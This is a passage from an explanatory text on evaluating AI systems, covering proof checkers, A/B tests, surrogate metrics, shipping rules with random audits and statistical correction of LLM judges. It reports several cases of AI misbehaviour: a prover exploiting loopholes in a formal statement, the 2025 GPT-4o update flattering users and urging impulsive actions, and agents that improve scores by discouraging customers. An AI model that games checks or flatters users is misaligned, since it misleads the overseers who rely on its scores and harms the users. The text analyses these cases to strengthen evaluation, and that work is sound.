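It's easy to miss that this statement allows p and q to be the same prime. Their difference is then 0, and the statement follows from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. An AI system could prove it in a few lines, and the checker would rightly accept the proof. Requiring p and q to be different wouldn't be enough in Lean, where subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero. Since 11 − 13 equals 0 in Lean, any two large primes would work if q is the smaller. The correct version requires q = p + 2.

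A system that searches for any proof the checker will accept is likely to find such loopholes, just as an optimiser finds the flaws in a judge. People therefore have to check the formal statement, and the definitions it uses, against the original. This is still much less work than checking the proof by hand, because a statement may be three lines long when its proof runs to thousands. An evaluator who can't follow the proof may well be able to read the theorem.

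The checker also doesn't test whether the theorem was worth proving. A system could produce a million correct theorems about sums that nobody needs. Mathematicians value some proofs because they explain why a result is true or introduce a method that works elsewhere, but a clumsy proof of the same statement also passes the checker.

### Which part of quality each check settles

| Check | What a pass establishes | What people still have to judge |
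|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The answer matches the recorded one | Whether the recorded answer is right and the question is clear |
| Software tests | The program behaves as required in the cases tested | Whether the cases cover the task, and whether the code is fit to keep |
| Mergeability criteria | The patch meets the conditions that maintainers wrote down | Whether maintainers would accept the patch itself |
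| End-state check | The system left the data in the specified state | Whether it followed the rules and treated the customer properly |
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what its author intended, and whether it matters |

The broadband company can use software to check that a promised credit reached the customer's bill in the right amount and that the agent changed nothing else on her account. These checks will catch failures that a judge reading a polite conversation would miss, so the company should run them on every conversation and report the results of each check separately. Specialists should also inspect a random sample of both passes and failures. If they inspected only failures, they could raise the agent's score by correcting those marked wrongly, but they would not find any conversations that were wrongly passed. None of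 the checks can show whether the customer understood the advice or whether her connection still drops every evening.

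## Do live experiments on users settle which system is better?

The broadband company's software can't detect whether a customer's connection still drops every evening, but her behaviour over the next week gives some evidence. The company can give two agents to different customers and count how many of each agent's customers come back with the same problem, without needing anyone to rate the replies. This can settle which agent does better on the chosen metric for those customers during the experiment. But the metric is another surrogate, and the worse agent can score better on it.

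### How an A/B test works

In an *A/B test*, a company randomly assigns each user to one of two versions of a product, keeps the user on that version throughout, and compares the two groups' averages on a chosen metric. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues call this metric the *overall evaluation criterion* in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012).

Suppose the broadband company assigns 25,000 customers to its old agent and 25,000 to a new one. Within seven days, 20% of the first group and 19% of the second report the same problem again. Because the company assigned customers at random, any other differences between the groups, such as the age of their routers or their patience, are due to chance. The gap is 2.8 times its standard error, so the new agent almost certainly caused it. The test also records what happened after the conversation, whereas a specialist scoring a reply has to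 predict whether the advice will work.

Such predictions are often wrong. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new title layout in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that raised advertising revenue so much that it set off an alarm. The gain was real, at 12% or over $100 million a year in the United States, and came without significant harm to the main measures of user experience. Results like this help explain why Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, calls A/B tests the gold standard for product decisions.

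But live tests need many users. With 25,000 customers per group, the company has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 19%. It needs about 100,000 per group to detect a fall of half a percentage point. Chou (2026) notes in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* that most changes to a subscription service such as Netflix affect retention too little to detect in everyday tests, so teams often use a more sensitive proxy, such as engagement, to decide. He recommends combining the two and relying more on retention as the test gets larger.

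### The fault that raised Bing's revenue

A bug in one of Bing's experiments gave users very poor search results, but queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Microsoft used both measures to judge Bing's progress. Kohavi and colleagues explain that people had to search again to find what they wanted, and clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad.

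They break the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The experiment can't measure a change in the number of users, because its design fixes how many are in each group. Sessions per user and queries per session can move in opposite directions. Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, or 20 queries in total. A fault that raises queries per session to 2.3 brings the total to 23. If the user later loses patience and has only 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 18.4, below the original 20.

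Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the main metric for search, because satisfied people come back. They also recommend reducing queries per session, but only if people still complete their tasks, since someone who gives up also makes fewer queries. The broadband company's count of repeat contacts can likewise fall because customers give up.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

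In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company approved it. The offline evaluations generally looked good, though none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each model at length before release, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' reaction and now calls this the wrong decision.

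A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI's live tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. The update had also added ratings of the same kind as a reward in training, so the live test partly measured how well the model had learned to get users' approval. The ratings may not have been the only cause of the flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to produce it.

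The expert testers were right this time, but one failure can't show how often their doubts are justified. OpenAI doesn't report how many good updates also felt slightly off to testers. It has still committed to blocking launches over such doubts, even when the A/B results look good. It also notes that its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. In effect, OpenAI now gives that written standard more weight than users' immediate approval.

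### Engagement, welfare and time

A longer experiment can reveal some of the harm that a short one misses. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most experiments on these platforms last between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years. The experts agreed that a change that improves a metric in the short run seldom harms it later, but they named exceptions, including changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing tests.

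The clearest cases involve quality:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users | Higher activity on most measures after one month | Lower activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
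| Bing deliberately made its results less relevant | More effort spent refining queries | Fewer return visits |

Sigerson and colleagues say a similar problem may exist for chatbots, where experiments change the model or its prompt. Such changes often affect the quality of what users read, so reversals may be more common for chatbots than for platforms in general. Nobody knows how common they are overall, because public evidence is scarce and companies usually stop experiments that start badly.

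Even a two-year test wouldn't necessarily measure welfare. A lonely user who talks to a flattering chatbot every night counts as a success on any measure of activity or retention, whether or not the conversations are good for him. To find out, the company would have to ask him later or measure something about his life outside the product. His later opinion would be better informed than a thumbs-up given on the spot, but it would still have the errors of human ratings.

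### Effects on other people

An A/B test compares the users of two versions, so it can miss or mismeasure effects on anyone else. If a chatbot encourages a user to send an angry message to his sister, he may give the reply a thumbs-up, but the test doesn't record what she thinks.

The two groups can also affect each other. Suppose the broadband company's engineers can make 100 visits a day, and each agent's customers normally get 50. A new agent requests visits more quickly, so its customers get 80 and the old agent's customers get 20. The test shows a large improvement in repairs, but if the company gives everyone the new agent, the engineers will still make only 100 visits. The company could stop the groups from competing for visits by assigning each region to one agent, provided that each region has its own engineers. The test would then need more customers for the same precision, because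 people in one region share outages and weather.

### Predicting a long-term effect from a short test

Waiting years for an outcome is often impractical, so economists have tried to predict it from early results. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction:

1. Take past records that contain both the short-term outcomes, S, and the long-term outcome, Y. Fit a model f(S, X) that predicts Y from S and from characteristics, X, that people had before any treatment.
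2. Run a short experiment with random assignment and record the same short-term outcomes.
3. Use the model to predict each participant's long-term outcome. This prediction is the *surrogate index*.
4. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

This is the same idea as calibrating a judge, but with several surrogates instead of one. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) sets out the two assumptions it needs besides random assignment. *Surrogacy* means that the short-term outcomes together satisfy Prentice's criterion, given the person's characteristics. *Comparability* means that the short-term outcomes have the same relationship to Y in the past records as in the experiment.

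Suppose the broadband company wants to know whether a new agent will keep more customers for a year. For simplicity, its index uses only one early outcome, whether a customer makes repeat contact in the first month. In the company's records, 90% of customers with no repeat contact stay for the year, compared with 70% of the others. In the experiment, 80% of the new agent's customers and 70% of the old agent's have no repeat contact. The index predicts that 86% of the new agent's customers will stay (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70%) and 84% of the old agent's, a gain of 2 percentage points.

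Surrogacy fails if the new agent avoids some repeat contacts by discouraging people. For example, if only 85% of its customers without a repeat contact stay, its true retention rate is 82%, and the change lowers retention by 2 points instead of raising it by 2. Comparability fails if a rival has cut its prices since the company collected its records. If only 80% of customers without a repeat contact and 50% of the others now stay, whichever agent they had, the true gain is 3 points rather than 2.

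Adding more short-term outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible. For example, a satisfaction survey might identify the discouraged customers. Bernard explains in *Estimating long term treatment effects without long term outcome data* that many surrogates together may capture effects that each one misses. But Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, write that strong surrogacy conditions "almost always fail in practice". Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, add that the standard method fails when something unobserved affects both the early and the late outcome. For instance, customers with old wiring may both call and leave more often, and an agent that reduces their calls without fixing the wiring won't make them stay.

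When its assumptions hold, the method can save years. Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training programme in California, where employment data from the first six quarters could have replaced nine years of data and reduced standard errors by 35%. That extra precision can mislead because, as *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) points out, any bias in the prediction model carries over to the estimate.

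### Netflix's check on 200 tests

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, analysed 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, which covered 1,098 new versions. They used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days, then checked whether the predicted and actual averages would lead to the same conclusion: a significant gain, a significant loss or neither.

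The 14-day and 63-day results agreed about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting "no effect" would have matched the 63-day result for about 79% of versions. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which makes agreement more likely.

The figures for launches are more informative. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant gain at 63 days. Netflix would have launched 65% of the versions with a significant gain at 63 days, and none that the longer test found significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could make up for the missed gains by running about 53% more tests (1 / 0.65 ≈ 1.53), and that two-week tests would free up more than enough capacity. This is a good case for using short tests in place of two-month tests when the algorithms are similar, but it provides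 no evidence about harms that take two years to appear.

A team can also make a surrogate unreliable by acting on it. A participant in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a platform where people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the platform starts sending everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60. The experts concluded that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", even if a company can run only a few.

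### Does a better offline score predict a better live result?

Many AI teams would like to skip live tests altogether for small changes. A team rewrites a prompt, runs both versions on a fixed set of tasks and wants to launch the new one if it scores higher. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that the usual evidence for an offline evaluation doesn't justify this. He distinguishes four kinds of validity:

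| Kind of validity | What has to match | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output-level | A judge's verdict on an output and a person's | Agreement between judge and people |
| Cross-system | How a benchmark ranks different models and how people rank them | Benchmark scores compared with human preferences |
| Unit-level | The surrogate and the outcome for the same user in one experiment | Both measurements on each user |
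| Trial-level | The effect of a product change on the score and its effect on the live outcome | A log of many past changes with both effects |

Only *trial-level surrogacy* tells a team whether to launch on the offline score. Unit-level surrogacy, which is Prentice's criterion, sounds as if it should be enough, but Schultzberg proves that either one can hold without the other. In his first example, each change affects the live outcome only through the score, so Prentice's criterion holds exactly in every experiment. But the effect of a higher score differs from one change to the next:

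| Change | Effect on score | Effect of each extra point of score | Effect on live outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

If the four kinds of change are equally common, a team that sees the score rise by 2 points still has a 50% chance of doing harm, the same as if it hadn't looked at the score.

In the second example, every change raises the average score and the average outcome by the same amount, so the offline effect predicts the live effect perfectly. But a single user's score is a noisy measurement, and its noise is unrelated to the noise in her outcome. Even if you know her score, knowing which version she had helps you predict her outcome, so Prentice's criterion fails.

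### A rule for shipping, testing or killing a change

Schultzberg's rule uses the log of past changes to estimate the risk of a new one. The team launches ("ships") the change if the probability that it fails to improve the live outcome is at most, say, 10%. The team abandons ("kills") the change if the probability that it helps is at most 10%. Otherwise the team runs an A/B test.

To calculate these probabilities, he assumes that the true effects of changes follow a normal distribution, both offline and live. Let x be the measured offline gain, μ_S and μ_Y the average offline and live effects of past changes, V_S and V_Y the variances of the true effects, C their covariance, and σ² the variance of the noise in the new offline measurement. The expected live effect is

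m(x) = μ_Y + (x − μ_S) × C / (V_S + σ²)

and its remaining variance is v = V_Y − C² / (V_S + σ²). The probability that the change doesn't help is Φ(−m(x) / √v), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

His worked example is a support agent much like the broadband company's. The live outcome is the share of problems resolved without a human or a repeat contact within seven days. Past changes raised the offline score by 0.5 points on average and the live outcome by 0.05. The true effects have variances of 4 and 0.09 and a squared correlation of 0.6, so their covariance is about 0.46. The noise variance is 1.

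| Measured offline gain | Expected live effect | Chance that the change doesn't help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Kill |
| 0 points | 0.00 points | 49% | A/B test |
| +2 points | +0.19 points | 19% | A/B test |
| +4 points | +0.38 points | 4% | Ship |

The exact limits are a gain of 2.94 points for shipping a change and a loss of 3.02 for killing it. Even with this fairly strong relationship, the team can use the rule to ship only 14% of changes and kill 6%, and still has to A/B test the other 80%.

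The log itself can hide a strong relationship, because both effects in it are noisy estimates. In the example, noise raises the variance of the offline effects from 4 to 5, so only 4/5 of it is real. It doubles the variance of the live effects from 0.09 to 0.18, so only half is real. The squared correlation in the log is therefore

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A team might reject a useful evaluation because it sees a correlation of 0.24 when the true correlation is 0.6. It can correct for this by subtracting the known noise variances before calculating the correlation, provided that the offline and live errors are unrelated. The errors are probably related if the team scores the same conversations in both. When the errors had a correlation of 0.3 in Schultzberg's simulations, the corrected figure averaged 0.86.

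The rule also requires past changes of the same kind as the new one. In one of his constructed examples, the score doesn't help predict effects on the outcome within either of two kinds of change, but one kind has larger effects on both the score and the outcome. Pooling the two kinds produces a squared correlation of 0.81. A company that mixes prompt edits with model replacements could make this mistake. A judge that is less accurate on one version's outputs adds a further bias.

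Even with a suitable log, the limits are uncertain. When Schultzberg simulated logs of 100 changes and set the permitted share of unhelpful launches at 5%, the rule exceeded that share for 20% of the logs. With 400 changes, it did so for only 6% of the logs, but few teams have tested that many changes of one kind.

### Why the rule needs random audits

Once the company follows the rule, it stops running live tests on changes with large offline gains, so it may not notice if those gains stop helping customers. The gains are quite likely to stop helping, because a team that knows the threshold for shipping will look for ways to raise the score.

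Schultzberg simulated such a failure. After a certain date, offline gains beyond 2 points began to reduce the live benefit. The simulated company kept shipping changes under the rule, and 31% of those shipped didn't help, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10%. The company was still running A/B tests on changes with moderate gains, but monitoring those tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

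His remedy is to run A/B tests anyway on some of the changes that would ship under the rule. These audited changes have to be chosen at random so that they represent the rest. When the simulated company audited 40% of them, it detected the failure in 96% of runs. Audits needn't delay a launch, because the company can release the change and keep a small group of users on the old version for comparison.

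Audits check the offline score against the live metric, so they can't detect a fault in the live metric. If OpenAI had applied this rule with thumbs-up ratings as the live metric, the GPT-4o update would probably have passed an audit.

### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of randomised headline tests between 2013 and 2015. He used 183 headline changes, each from a separate test. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live outcome was the share of people who clicked.

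Both effects were measured fairly precisely, so noise would reduce the squared correlation only to about 68% of its true value. After correction for noise, the squared correlation was still just 0.023. The rule would have required an offline gain of 134 points on a scale that allows at most 100, so all 183 changes would have needed an A/B test.

This shows that the rule can prevent reliance on a weak evaluation, but not that offline evaluations are generally weak. Schultzberg deliberately chose a judge that rated informativeness when the outcome was clicks, and a headline can attract clicks by withholding information. For readers, the judge's rating may even be closer to the ideal judgement than the click rate is.

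### Can language models stand in for the users?

Some companies want to replace the people in an A/B test with language models. They give a model a user's characteristics, show it one version of the product and record its response. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) treats these responses as surrogates for human behaviour. The company can use human experiments to learn how the model's responses relate to people's and correct for the difference, so the model needn't behave exactly like a person. The correction works under the same two assumptions as the surrogate index. The simulated response has to capture the whole effect of the change on people, and its relationship to human behaviour has to be the same in the new experiment as in the old ones.

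Persson and colleagues tested this on 417 Upworthy experiments in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Among real visitors, questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's average predictions implied a fall of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect. The best correction raised this to 0.079 points, which is still about a third too small, though the researchers say it closes the gap because the remaining difference is within sampling error.

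The company can test the assumptions only on changes that people have already tried. Suppose it has corrected its simulated customers using data from dozens of changes to the wording of replies. It can check that the correction works for wording, but that is little evidence of how people will react to an agent that telephones them. Simulation would be most useful for such unfamiliar changes, because the company can often guess the effect of familiar ones. Persson and colleagues conclude that an A/B test on people is correct by design, while one on language models is "correct only by assumption". For long-term effects, the company would need two sets of assumptions, one linking simulated responses to human ones and another linking early responses to later ones.

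A small trial with people can check a simulation of a new change. Persson and colleagues recommend a larger trial when the change is less familiar or launching it by mistake would do more harm. For a very novel and risky change, they would run the trial almost entirely with people and use the language model only to suggest ideas to try.

### What live tests can't reach

Live tests are poor at finding rare harms. Suppose an agent gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations. A test with 50,000 conversations will probably contain no such case. The company would need about 2.4 million conversations for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new agent has doubled the rate. Someone would also have to recognise the bad advice each time. Yet the harm may be large after launch. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew its update, according to OpenAI's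 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each user had one conversation a week, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 5,000 dangerous replies a week.

Users also can't react to differences they don't notice. If a new agent makes false statements in 2% of its replies instead of 4%, most customers won't notice, and an A/B test may find no difference in satisfaction or repeat contacts. The company would be wrong to conclude that the agents are equally good, because the false statements may still cost customers money later. Specialists with access to the facts are a better oracle here, even though they see far fewer replies. Schultzberg notes that his rule also has trouble with such cases. It assumes that each extra point of offline quality is worth the same amount online, which isn't true if small improvements go unnoticed.

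Some systems are too dangerous to test on users. OpenAI completes its safety checks before it exposes anyone to a new model in an A/B test, and for its most capable models these include checks on whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A live test would risk the harm that these checks are meant to prevent. Evaluators could simulate users instead, but they couldn't compare the simulated users with real ones, because nobody is allowed to use the system. They have to decide from offline evidence, without live results to check how well that evidence predicts harm.

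## How far can a few trusted labels correct a cheap judge?

An evaluator who must rely on offline evidence usually has a judge that can score every reply for almost nothing and an oracle that can label a few hundred. The judge's average is precise but biased. The oracle's average is an unbiased measure of the oracle's own verdicts, but it has a wide margin of error because it uses so few labels. The three main statistical methods for combining the two all use the labelled replies to estimate the judge's errors, then adjust the judge's average over all the replies.

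### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Suppose the broadband company's judge approves 60% of a new agent's replies. Specialists have labelled a sample of them. The judge approved 90% of the replies that the specialists called good (its sensitivity) and rejected 70% of those they called bad (its specificity). The formula for recovering the true rate then gives

(0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%

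Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and add confidence intervals. They note that the direction of the bias depends on the system being judged. The company's judge overrates any agent whose true rate is below 75% and underrates any agent above it, because its two kinds of mistake cancel at 75%.

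The correction has a price, because dividing by 0.60 also magnifies any error in the estimated sensitivity and specificity. If the judge has scored so many replies that its own average is practically exact, the variance of the corrected rate is

[(1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where θ is the true rate, q₁ the sensitivity, q₀ the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of good and bad replies that the specialists labelled. With 100 of each, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 41% to 59%. If the company had ignored the judge and simply averaged 200 specialist labels from a random sample, the standard error would have been 3.5 points. Using the judge has made the estimate worse.

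Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a better estimate than the human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the replies are good. At 90%, the correction is better when between 17% and 83% of replies are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

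A judge's error rates also depend on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a model's answers fixed and changed only the balance of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples shown to the judge. When the examples leaned towards "yes", measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one set of questions about videos and by 15.6 points on another. Examples that leaned towards "no" caused no comparable distortion. The experiment used only one judge, but its results are a good reason to collect new labels after editing a judge's examples.

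### Adding back the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average on the unlabelled replies and adds the average error found on the labelled ones:

estimate = average judge verdict (unlabelled) + average of (oracle − judge) (labelled)

Suppose the judge approves 60% of 10,000 unlabelled replies. On 200 labelled replies, it approves 62% and the specialists approve 51%. The judge's rate is 11 points higher than the specialists', so subtracting 11 points from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 49%.

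The same calculation can start from the specialists' 51% and use the judge to correct for chance differences between the labelled replies and the others. The judge's approval rate was 2 points higher for the labelled replies, which suggests that they were slightly better than usual, so PPI subtracts 2 points.

Taking off the full 2 points is too much, because the judge's verdicts only partly track the specialists'. A tuned version called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ:

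estimate = oracle average (labelled) + λ × (judge average (unlabelled) − judge average (labelled))

With many unlabelled replies, the best λ is the covariance of the two verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdict. For the company's judge, λ is 0.15 / 0.24 = 0.625, which gives an estimate of 49.75%.

With the tuned version, the variance falls to 1 − r² times what the labels alone would give, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the oracle's. Each label is then worth 1 / (1 − r²) labels without a judge.

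| Correlation with the oracle | What 100 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.39 | 118 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |
| 0.95 | 1,026 |

A correlation of 0.7 therefore roughly halves the number of labels needed. These figures already assume an unlimited supply of judge verdicts, so having the judge score more replies wouldn't improve them.

### How the corrections are related

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the best correction depends on the oracle's average verdict on replies given the same verdict by the judge, written E[Y | judge's verdict]. Plain PPI in effect assumes that this average equals the judge's verdict. Tuned PPI estimates it with a straight line. When the judge can only approve or reject, a straight line is enough because there are only two points, and no other method is more precise than tuned PPI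 in large samples.

For the company's judge, with 200 labels and a true rate of 50%, the methods compare like this:

| Method | Standard error | Specialist labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.6 points | 120 |
| Specialists alone | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Plain PPI | 3.1 points | 263 |
| Tuned PPI | 2.8 points | 320 |

Rogan–Gladen comes last because it ignores what share of the labelled replies was good. This wastes information when the labelled replies are a random sample of the agent's output, but it helps when they aren't. Suppose the company reuses labels from an older agent, 75% of whose replies were good. The judge's mistakes cancel out at that rate, so PPI finds an average error of zero and leaves the new agent's score at 60%. Rogan–Gladen still gives the correct 50%, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for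 both agents, which they wouldn't be if the new agent were more flattering.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on real votes from Chatbot Arena, using three sets of 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and a rival. They treated the human votes as the truth, gave each method 10% of them, and repeated this with 1,000 random samples. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. Depending on the judge and the rival, the uncorrected 90% intervals contained the true win rate almost always or never. The tuned PPI intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide on average, on a 100-point scale. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide.

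These judges were too weak to help much. Against Qwen3-235B, for example, GPT-5.2 had an estimated sensitivity of 0.64 and specificity of 0.50, which add up to 1.14, while guessing would give 1. If those estimates are right, tuned PPI could reduce the number of labels needed by only about 2%, and plain PPI would need about 70% more labels than using the votes alone. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 votes in each sample would have given intervals of 23 to 26 points without a judge, so none of the corrections improved on using the votes alone.

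### Calibrating a continuous score

A judge that scores from 0 to 100 gives more information than one that only approves or rejects, and a curve can fit the relationship between its scores and the oracle's better than a straight line. Landesberg and Narayan fit the curve with *isotonic regression*, which assumes only that a higher judge score never means a lower oracle score on average. Suppose the judge gives equal numbers of labelled replies 60, 70, 80 and 90, and specialists give these groups averages of 50, 66, 62 and 80. The specialists rated the group the judge scored 80 lower than the group it scored 70, so the method merges the two groups and gives both their combined average, 64. The calibrated scores are 50, 64, 64 and 80, which have the same average as the specialists' scores, 64.5.

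Before this step, the curve can also account for the reply's length. If specialists rate long replies lower than the judge's scores would predict, the calibration lowers those replies' scores.

The estimate then has the same form as PPI:

estimate = average of f(S) (all replies) + average of (Y − f(S)) (labelled replies)

For the second average, the evaluator predicts each labelled reply's label with a curve fitted without that reply. Otherwise, the curve would partly fit the noise in that label, and its errors would look too small.

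The curve is also uncertain, because a different sample of labels would produce a different one. To allow for this, Landesberg and Narayan use the *bootstrap*. They redraw the sample of prompts 2,000 times, refit the curve each time, and see how much the estimate varies.

In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a flexible curve gave narrower intervals than a straight line when the true relationship was curved, and made no difference when it was straight. Landesberg and Narayan report a much larger advantage for their calibrated estimate over Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 preference pairs, with a typical error of 0.004 instead of 0.061 and intervals nine times narrower. But Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of the usual corrections, so a comparison with tuned PPI would have been a better test of the value of continuous scores. Their results also confirmed Rogan–Gladen's advantage when the share of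 preferred answers differs between the calibration and test data. With a share of about 50% in the test data but 30% or 70% in the calibration data, the calibrated estimate was off by 0.14, while Rogan–Gladen was off by at most 0.007.

### The Causal Judge Evaluation benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan's main test of calibration used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five systems answered each prompt: Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5 was the oracle. GPT-5 scored every reply, so they could compare each estimate with the oracle's full average. They varied the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and the share with oracle labels from 5% to 100%, and ran each combination 50 times.

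| | Raw judge scores | Calibrated scores, using length |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems in the right order | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Best system identified | 79.6% | 89.5% |
| Typical error in a system's level, from 0 to 1 | 0.083 | 0.026 |
| 95% intervals that contained the oracle's level | 0% | about 95% |

The last two rows leave out the unhelpful system, whose level the calibration got badly wrong.

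The raw scores were much better for ranking than for estimating levels. They ordered nine pairs in ten correctly, but their 95% intervals never contained the true level because the intervals were narrow and centred on a biased average. Even after calibration, the intervals contained the true level only 15–52% of the time when the researchers treated the fitted curve as exact. The researchers needed the bootstrap to reach about 95%.

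The ranking figures make both methods look better than they are, because four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful system. If both methods always ranked it last, they ordered about 85% and 91% of the other six pairs correctly. One of those six is nearly impossible to order, because it is the same model with two random seeds.

When all the prompts were used and 5% of them had oracle labels, calibration ordered 99% of pairs correctly. Evaluating the five systems cost about $4, compared with $55 for labelling everything with GPT-5. This saving depends on correcting all five systems with one set of about 250 labels, which works only if the same calibration holds for each system.

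The researchers also tried to save money by reusing the first system's replies. In principle, an evaluator can estimate a new system's quality by giving more weight to the old replies that the new system would be likely to write. But this method ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing, even after the researchers stabilised the weights. This is mainly because a language model can answer a prompt in so many ways that the first system hardly ever writes the replies typical of the new one. An evaluator should generate new replies instead, which is cheap.

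### Is the judge better at comparing than at scoring?

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a public sample of this data, with 480 labelled replies from the first system. The judge's scores correlated only 0.39 with the oracle's. One reason is that the judge gave 61% of the replies the same score, 0.85. At this correlation, a straight-line correction would save only about 15% of the labels.

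Sood then compared the replies in pairs. When the judge gave two replies different scores, it agreed with the oracle about which was better 73.6% of the time. Most of these pairs were replies to different prompts, so the figure partly reflects which prompts were easy. When both replies answered the same prompt, the judge agreed with the oracle in 22 of the 26 pairs it didn't score as ties (84.6%). He concludes that an evaluator should use such a judge to estimate how often one system beats another, and calibrate that win rate instead of an average score.

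A win rate is easier to interpret than a gap of 0.05 on an unexplained scale, but these data are weak evidence of the judge's skill at comparing. It can spot a bad system, but it can't be relied on to choose between two good ones. Of the 26 comparisons, 18 involved the unhelpful system, and the judge got all of them right. It got only 4 of the other 8 right, which is no better than guessing, and it scored another 23 comparisons as ties.

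### What an audit can detect

Landesberg and Narayan recommend a *transport audit* before a calibration is reused on a new system. The evaluator collects 50 to 200 oracle labels from that system and tests whether the errors Y − f(S) average zero. If they don't, the evaluator recalibrates with labels from the new system or makes no claim about its level of quality.

The audit showed that the calibrated judge overrated the unhelpful system by 0.31. In a separate test on programming tasks, it detected an average error of −0.065 when GPT-4o-mini judged its own code.

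A judge that passes a test for bias may still be biased. If its errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average error over 100 labels has a standard error of 0.03. A bias must then be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.08, for a test at the usual 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

| Audit labels | Standard error | Smallest bias that the audit reliably detects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.042 | 0.12 |
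| 100 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.021 | 0.06 |
| 1,800 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

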